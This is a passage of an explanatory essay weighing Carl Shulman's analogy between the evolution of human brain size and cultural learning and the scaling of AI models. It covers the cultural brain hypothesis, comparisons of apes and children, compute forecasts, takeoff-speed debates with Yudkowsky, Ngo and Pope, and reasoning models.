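In Henrich's 2004 model, people's abilities are fixed. The closest published version of Shulman's full feedback loop is the "cultural brain hypothesis", which Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues turned into a computer model in 2018. In that model, a larger brain raises the risk of death but can hold more useful knowledge, which reduces that risk. Brain size, the length of childhood and the stock of knowledge evolve together, and under some conditions they drive one another upwards, as Shulman proposes. This shows that the mechanism can work, but doesn't establish that human brains evolved this way.

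Henrich and Muthukrishna nevertheless reach a conclusion in tension with Shulman's. They deny that human achievements come from "innate brainpower or raw computational capacities" and criticise Herculano-Houzel for looking for the explanation in individual brains. They think the 56 billion neurons humans gained over about two million years were for learning from others and passing knowledge on, not for solving problems individually.

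Henrich illustrates the point with 27 American frontiersmen who tried to cross the Isthmus of Panama in 1854. They had human brains, language and ample supplies, but they couldn't make working fishhooks or tell which plants were safe to eat, and six died. The local Cuna people had lived well in the same forest for centuries.

Shulman also thinks that learning from others made the extra neurons worth having, so the two views are closer than they sound. The frontiersmen's example shows that a large brain is not enough without the right experience, but it doesn't show that a smaller brain could have learned what the Cuna knew.

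Timing is a more serious problem for both accounts. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, find the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, in stone tools that were too difficult to learn to make just by watching. Earlier tools changed little over hundreds of thousands of years, and a bonobo raised by humans has made the simplest kind. But *Homo erectus* appeared well before then, and Herculano-Houzel estimates that it already had about twice as many neurons as the australopiths.

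If culture became cumulative only after that, something else must have caused the first doubling. Henrich dates the start of cumulative culture to well over a million years ago. Knowledge of plants, fire or tracking might leave few traces, so the lack of early evidence doesn't rule out his date, but it leaves the first half of the account with little direct support.

### Apes, children and teaching

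In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues made the best-known comparison of apes and children. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as finding hidden food and comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On social problems, such as following a gesture or copying a solution, the children got about 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees about 36 per cent. Henrich cites this work as evidence that humans are much better than other apes at learning from others.

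The children had the larger brains but did no better on the physical tasks, which counts against the idea that a larger brain simply makes its owner better at everything. The result fits better with Shulman's view, because he expects most of the benefit to come through years of learning, and children have hardly begun at two and a half. But their early lead in social skills suggests that humans also differ in what they are prepared to learn from. Shulman allows for this when he lists motivation to copy among the things that evolution changed. His 2021 parallel with machine learning also included "reward functions" alongside model size and experience.

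Other experiments examine why ape culture doesn't build on itself. O'Madagain and Tomasello describe one in which chimpanzees learned one way to solve a problem and then saw three others solve it differently. The chimpanzees kept to their own method even if the new one brought a greater reward, while children switched. As a result, once everyone in a group of chimpanzees has some solution, a better one can't spread.

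Recent work shows that chimpanzees can do more than Shulman's summary suggests. In a 2024 study, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle box that needed several steps in the right order. None solved it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the solution. Alice Bridges and colleagues found in the same year that bumblebees, too, could learn from a trained companion a task they had failed to work out alone.

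So humans are not the only animals that can learn things they could not have invented themselves, and since bees can do it, it doesn't require a large brain. But people invented the techniques in both experiments, and neither experiment showed animals improving a technique repeatedly, which the feedback Shulman describes depends on. His claim that other primates are bad at keeping skills now looks too strong, but his claim that they don't accumulate skills nearly as fast as humans do still holds.

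### Cooperation, or a by-product

Michael Tomasello has a rival explanation based on cooperation. He and O'Madagain argue that humans gained "shared intentionality", the ability and desire to pursue a goal together, each knowing that the other is doing so. They suggest that it evolved when early humans had to hunt or forage together to survive. Someone who depends on a good hunting partner has a reason to train one. A teacher who presses learners to change their methods can break the deadlock that holds chimpanzees back. Language later let people teach general rules instead of single cases, and then argue about the reasons for those rules.

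This account doesn't need a large increase in brain size to start the process, which would make the number of neurons less important than Shulman thinks. The crucial change is a new kind of motivation and social understanding, which is closer to the improvement in design that he wants to leave out of his explanation. But the two explanations can be combined, because teaching makes a brain that can absorb what the teacher knows more valuable. Cooperation may therefore have started a feedback loop that then enlarged the brain. The experiments show that children and apes differ in both respects today, but not which difference came first.

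Other researchers doubt that selection favoured bigger brains at all. In Mauricio González-Forero's 2024 model, selection acts on fertility, and the brain expands because its growth is genetically linked to ovarian follicle development. That link arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture. *The brain grew and the face shrank*, a news report by Yogev Israeli (2026), describes an analysis of dozens of fossil skulls that attributes a much larger role to chance mutations, biological constraints and the protection culture provided than researchers had assumed.

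If either is right, the growth of the brain is poor evidence that the benefits of intelligence outweighed its drawbacks, and Shulman's account of that trade-off is much weaker. His comparison with AI would be weakened less, because it depends mainly on what a larger brain can do once it has something to learn, rather than on why the brain grew.

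## What the argument implies for AI scaling and takeoff

Shulman compares brain size to the size of a neural network, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and childhood to the network's training. AI developers have been increasing both network size and the amount of training.

The costs are very different, though. For an animal that might die at any time, the cost of a longer childhood grows exponentially. For a developer, Shulman told Patel, the cost of more training is almost linear. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a language model at

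6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. Training the same model on twice as much text therefore costs about twice as much.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which Shulman cited to Yudkowsky, Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times the compute lowers a model's prediction error by only about 11 per cent. The pattern had held over eight or nine tenfold increases. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman said this made him "pretty confident of the next couple" but not of ten more.

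Shulman's argument also depends on small reductions in error continuing to bring useful abilities. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if GPT-4 followed the graphs and still seemed not much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep matching the measurements, and he was right about GPT-4. Patel mentioned that GPT-4 got a B on a quantum information test set by his old professor, Scott Aaronson, and that he had got a C on the final himself.

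### Millions of years of education

Patel asked whether animals follow anything like the Chinchilla scaling law. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, set out this law for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They found the two should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Shulman replied that by this standard a human-sized brain should get "many millions of years of education".

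He gave no working, but a simple calculation produces a similar figure. The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If each counts as a parameter, the ideal amount of training is

10¹⁴ × 20 = 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens

Someone who read 10 tokens a second and never slept would need about 6 million years to read roughly 2 quadrillion tokens. By the age of 20, this reader would have seen about 6 billion, or roughly 1/300,000 of the total.

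All of these assumptions are doubtful. Nobody knows how many parameters a connection is worth, and people learn from what they see, hear and do as well as from words. If a second of experience is worth 10,000 tokens instead of 10, the estimate falls to about 6,000 years. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the ratio in networks that predict text, and Shulman acknowledged that brains learn more from each example. But even 6,000 years is far longer than a childhood, so his point that animals are undertrained doesn't depend on the exact figure.

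Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. The ratio gives the best model for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so training them for much longer often saves money overall. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The imaginary reader would need about 600 million years at that ratio.

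More education does not necessarily bring proportionally more ability. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, recorded in 2024, Shulman said that people with university degrees can earn twice as much as those with only some high school, and people with graduate degrees four times as much. He thought it plausible that a million years of education would raise earnings to 4, 8 or 16 times a typical graduate's wage, but did not expect it to multiply them by 10,000. He extrapolated this estimate from human wages, as he did his figures for the value of intelligence to elephants.

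### Forecasting by orders of magnitude

In the 2000s, Shulman had no direct way to tell how much compute human-level AI would need, so he looked for limits. At the low end, he doubted that programmers could get there with the computing power of a tiny fraction of an insect's brain, which was all that early computers offered. At the high end, the compute needed to rerun evolution should be more than enough, since engineers can avoid much of evolution's waste, such as by improving one network continuously instead of discarding what it has learned in every generation. He spread his belief fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, giving weight to totals of 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations.

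The chance of reaching human-level AI in a given period then depends on how much of this range developers cross. According to figures Shulman cited from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the compute used to train AI systems had grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of that growth took the 58 years to 2010, and the rest took 13 years, so the pace had roughly quadrupled. Shulman thought the current expansion would cover about half of the remaining range in ten years or so. He therefore thought there was about a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive during this expansion, assuming it ever arrives.

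Much of this growth came from rising budgets, which cannot keep multiplying. In 2023 Shulman thought companies could reach a $100 billion training run with the chip factories that already existed or were on the way, but a trillion-dollar run would need more factories. If $100 billion isn't enough and software progress also slows, further AI progress will depend on growth in the economy and population. Patel put economic growth at 2 per cent a year, a rate at which the economy would take 116 years to grow tenfold. Shulman therefore thinks human-level AI is much more likely to arrive in a year of rapid expansion than in a year after that expansion stalls.

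The expansion has continued so far. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, a tenfold increase in just under two years.

The method's weakness is that it treats compute as the main constraint. If a rare discovery about the design of minds explains the human-chimp gap, developers could increase compute through Shulman's whole range and still lack that discovery. In their 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered whether biology can help estimate how much compute AI needs. Yudkowsky compared this to estimating a computer's power consumption from a human's. Both use energy, but so differently that one figure is almost no guide to the other. Shulman's range is wide enough to allow for large differences between brains and machines, but his probabilities depend heavily on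 where he puts its ends.

### Why takeoff could still be fast

Shulman argues that steady growth in compute need not mean a slow takeoff, based on computer chip data in the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Over the period it covers, computing per dollar rose a million-fold, while the labour needed to sustain that progress rose 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of computing per dollar and a little over four of labour, or almost five for each doubling of labour.

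People often cite these figures to show that progress is getting harder, but they also imply that it would speed up if AI systems did the research. Twice as much compute can run twice as many AI researchers, while the next doubling needs only about 16 per cent more work, so it takes 58 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes seven months and the third takes four. An infinite series of such doublings would fit into less than two and a half years, although physical limits would stop it first.

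The calculation assumes that only research labour limits progress. But chips also need factories and machinery, and Shulman accepts that any other necessary input could become a bottleneck. This is partly why he expects software to improve first. Companies can run a better algorithm immediately on the chips they already own, while a better chip design requires making new chips.

In 2023 Shulman estimated that software progress was doubling effective compute about every eight months, and thought that help from AI could cut this to four months, then two, then one. This feedback becomes important when AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 or 100 per cent. AI with serious weaknesses could do that, because it is cheap and developers can run thousands of copies. Shulman thinks an intelligence explosion will be well under way by the time AI is at least as good as people at everything. In 2024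 he described a similar pattern to 80,000 Hours, with a doubling time of about a year falling to six months, then three, then one by the time AI is roughly human-level. Both accounts are compatible with his 2021 forecast of an explosion within a year of broadly human-level AI.

### Economic effects before the threshold

In 2021 Shulman expected AI to have large economic effects before that point. He reviewed the American economy by sector and found plenty of work that regulation would not stop AI from doing, including manufacturing, warehouses, sales and most of software development. He thought very capable chatbots alone could more than double GDP.

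Yudkowsky expected "business-as-usual in GDP until shortly before the world ends". In his discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he said that a car that can handle 99 per cent of road situations is almost worthless, and that 95 per cent of the technology for a self-replicating organism brings less than 10 per cent of the impact. He also expected laws and unambitious companies to waste many of AI's opportunities. Shulman replied that past growth figures already reflect a normal amount of human stupidity, and that AI's effect would still be huge even if stupidity reduced it by a similar amount.

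Patel suggested that AI progress might depend on a few exceptional researchers, such as Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, so AI that could do only easier work would hardly speed up progress. Shulman thought automating the easier work would still help, but he agreed that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the benefits come only with full human-level AI. The economy could therefore behave as Yudkowsky expects even if Shulman is right about brains.

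Shulman also suggested judging how close the change is by how much the computer industry's revenue grows when the amount of computing doubles. He told 80,000 Hours that each doubling has historically raised revenue by only about 15 per cent. As AI learns to replace workers across more tasks, he expects each doubling of computing to at least double revenue, because an extra computer will then be more like an extra worker.

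### Was culture a one-time threshold?

Shulman's explanation of human evolution also includes a threshold, the point when groups began to gain skills faster than they lost them. Whether we should expect a similar threshold in AI depends on why culture had such a large effect.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued to Yudkowsky that a sudden cultural shift caused part of humanity's rapid rise, and that nothing like it will happen when developers train AI. Yudkowsky replied that AI will have advantages humans lacked. For example, people cannot join their brains to make a larger one, but developers may be able to keep adding compute to an AI system. Ngo answered that, at the time, it was hard to get neural networks to use more compute while running. Yudkowsky thought someone would probably have to invent better designs that could use it before general intelligence became practical.

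Yudkowsky then argued that one threshold in human history is a reason to expect others in AI. Ngo answered that people will fill in for whatever AI does badly, which should make its effects more gradual. He also said that culture changed humans suddenly because they had nobody to learn it from, and that they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had already had a culture. He argued that AI does have an existing culture to learn from, because it can learn from human writing.

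In an earlier essay, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo was less confident that AI progress would be gradual. He pointed out that culture becomes more useful very quickly as copying improves. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, it passes through an average of ten people before someone gets it wrong, and at 95 per cent it passes through 20. AI researchers might also miss a simple improvement for years, as evolution did. If more compute makes that improvement more valuable, finding it late would cause a larger jump than finding it early.

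Quintin Pope makes the strongest case that the human threshold is irrelevant to AI. He argues that in most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Culture let humans keep some of it, and progress suddenly accelerated. AI developers don't discard what their models learn on anything like this scale, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

Jan Kulveit, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the biology in Pope's argument. Animals already pass information to their young through imitation, teaching and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. About 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which seems useful for copying. If animals could already pass on what they learned, Pope has not explained why only humans took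 off. Kulveit suggests that culture may have been more like a piece of code that humans stumbled on, which then led to useful discoveries such as fire and trade. If so, AI could stumble on something similar.

Kulveit also suspects that AI training still has large waste to remove. For example, GPT-4 does not retain something new that a person explains to it once they open a new conversation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) makes a related criticism of companies that build special exercises to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that if these companies were close to a system that learned like a human, they would not need to train it on each skill in advance.

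Ngo and Pope are right that AI starts with a culture humans took thousands of years to build. But absorbing a culture is different from adding to it, and AI systems that learned continuously and shared everything they learned might still improve very suddenly. Shulman's argument about brain size gives no reason to expect this or to rule it out.

### The tests set in 2021

Shulman said Yudkowsky's view would gain support from "huge kinks in loss graphs" for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The kinks would have to come from a local discovery with a much bigger effect than the transformer, not from more inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that his view made such kinks much more likely, but didn't predict them within three years.

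Yudkowsky's own test was whether GPT-style systems would stop improving without "any architectural innovation". Christiano thought "any" was a silly standard, because OpenAI had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky said he would count the transformer but not those changes. He declined to say what else would count because he didn't want to give developers ideas, so it is hard to say now whether anything has met the test.

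The most important change since then came in late 2024, when OpenAI began releasing reasoning models. These models write out long chains of thought before answering. They learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74 per cent of the problems on a competition for strong high-school students, where its earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12 per cent. A year later, DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reported 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

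These huge jumps are in benchmark scores rather than loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, while a benchmark score counts finished solutions, so it can rise suddenly even when reliability improves smoothly. If a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes fewer than 1 per cent of proofs. At 99 per cent it completes 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent. Reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers instead of better prediction, so its effects needn't appear on an ordinary loss graph. So Shulman's test, taken literally, doesn't fit the way these models learn.

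The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better guide to the overall pace because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the best score had risen nearly twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. This is a clear acceleration, but not a jump of several years' progress in a single step. It seems to have begun some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so reasoning models may not explain all of it.

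On Shulman's reading, reinforcement learning was a new way to use compute. OpenAI found that o1 improved steadily with more training and more time to think, and other companies soon built reasoning models of their own. The transformer remained the basis of these systems. This use of reinforcement learning looks more like a useful invention in a growing industry than the huge local discovery he described.

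On Yudkowsky's reading, making GPT-style models bigger wasn't enough, and developers had to change how the models learned. The change also gave models a good way to use more compute while running, which he had told Ngo would probably have to come before general intelligence. But it was a new training method, not a new architecture, so it meets his test only if "architectural innovation" includes training methods.

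According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, the first reasoning models raised hopes that human-level AI was close, scepticism grew during 2025, and by early 2026 many experts suddenly expected an intelligence explosion soon. Yet 80,000 Hours judged that AI had been getting a bit more useful every month throughout this period.

How much AI helps with AI research bears more directly on takeoff. If AI agents could do half of every researcher's work without help, and checking the results took no time, researchers' productivity would double, which is enough for the feedback Shulman describes. In 2023 he told Patel that AI was giving researchers at leading labs little help with the work they knew best, and more with coding outside their expertise. He thought this still freed some of their time for the work that limits progress. The gain will be smaller if, as Patel suspected,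 the researchers who matter most spend little time on tasks that AI can do.
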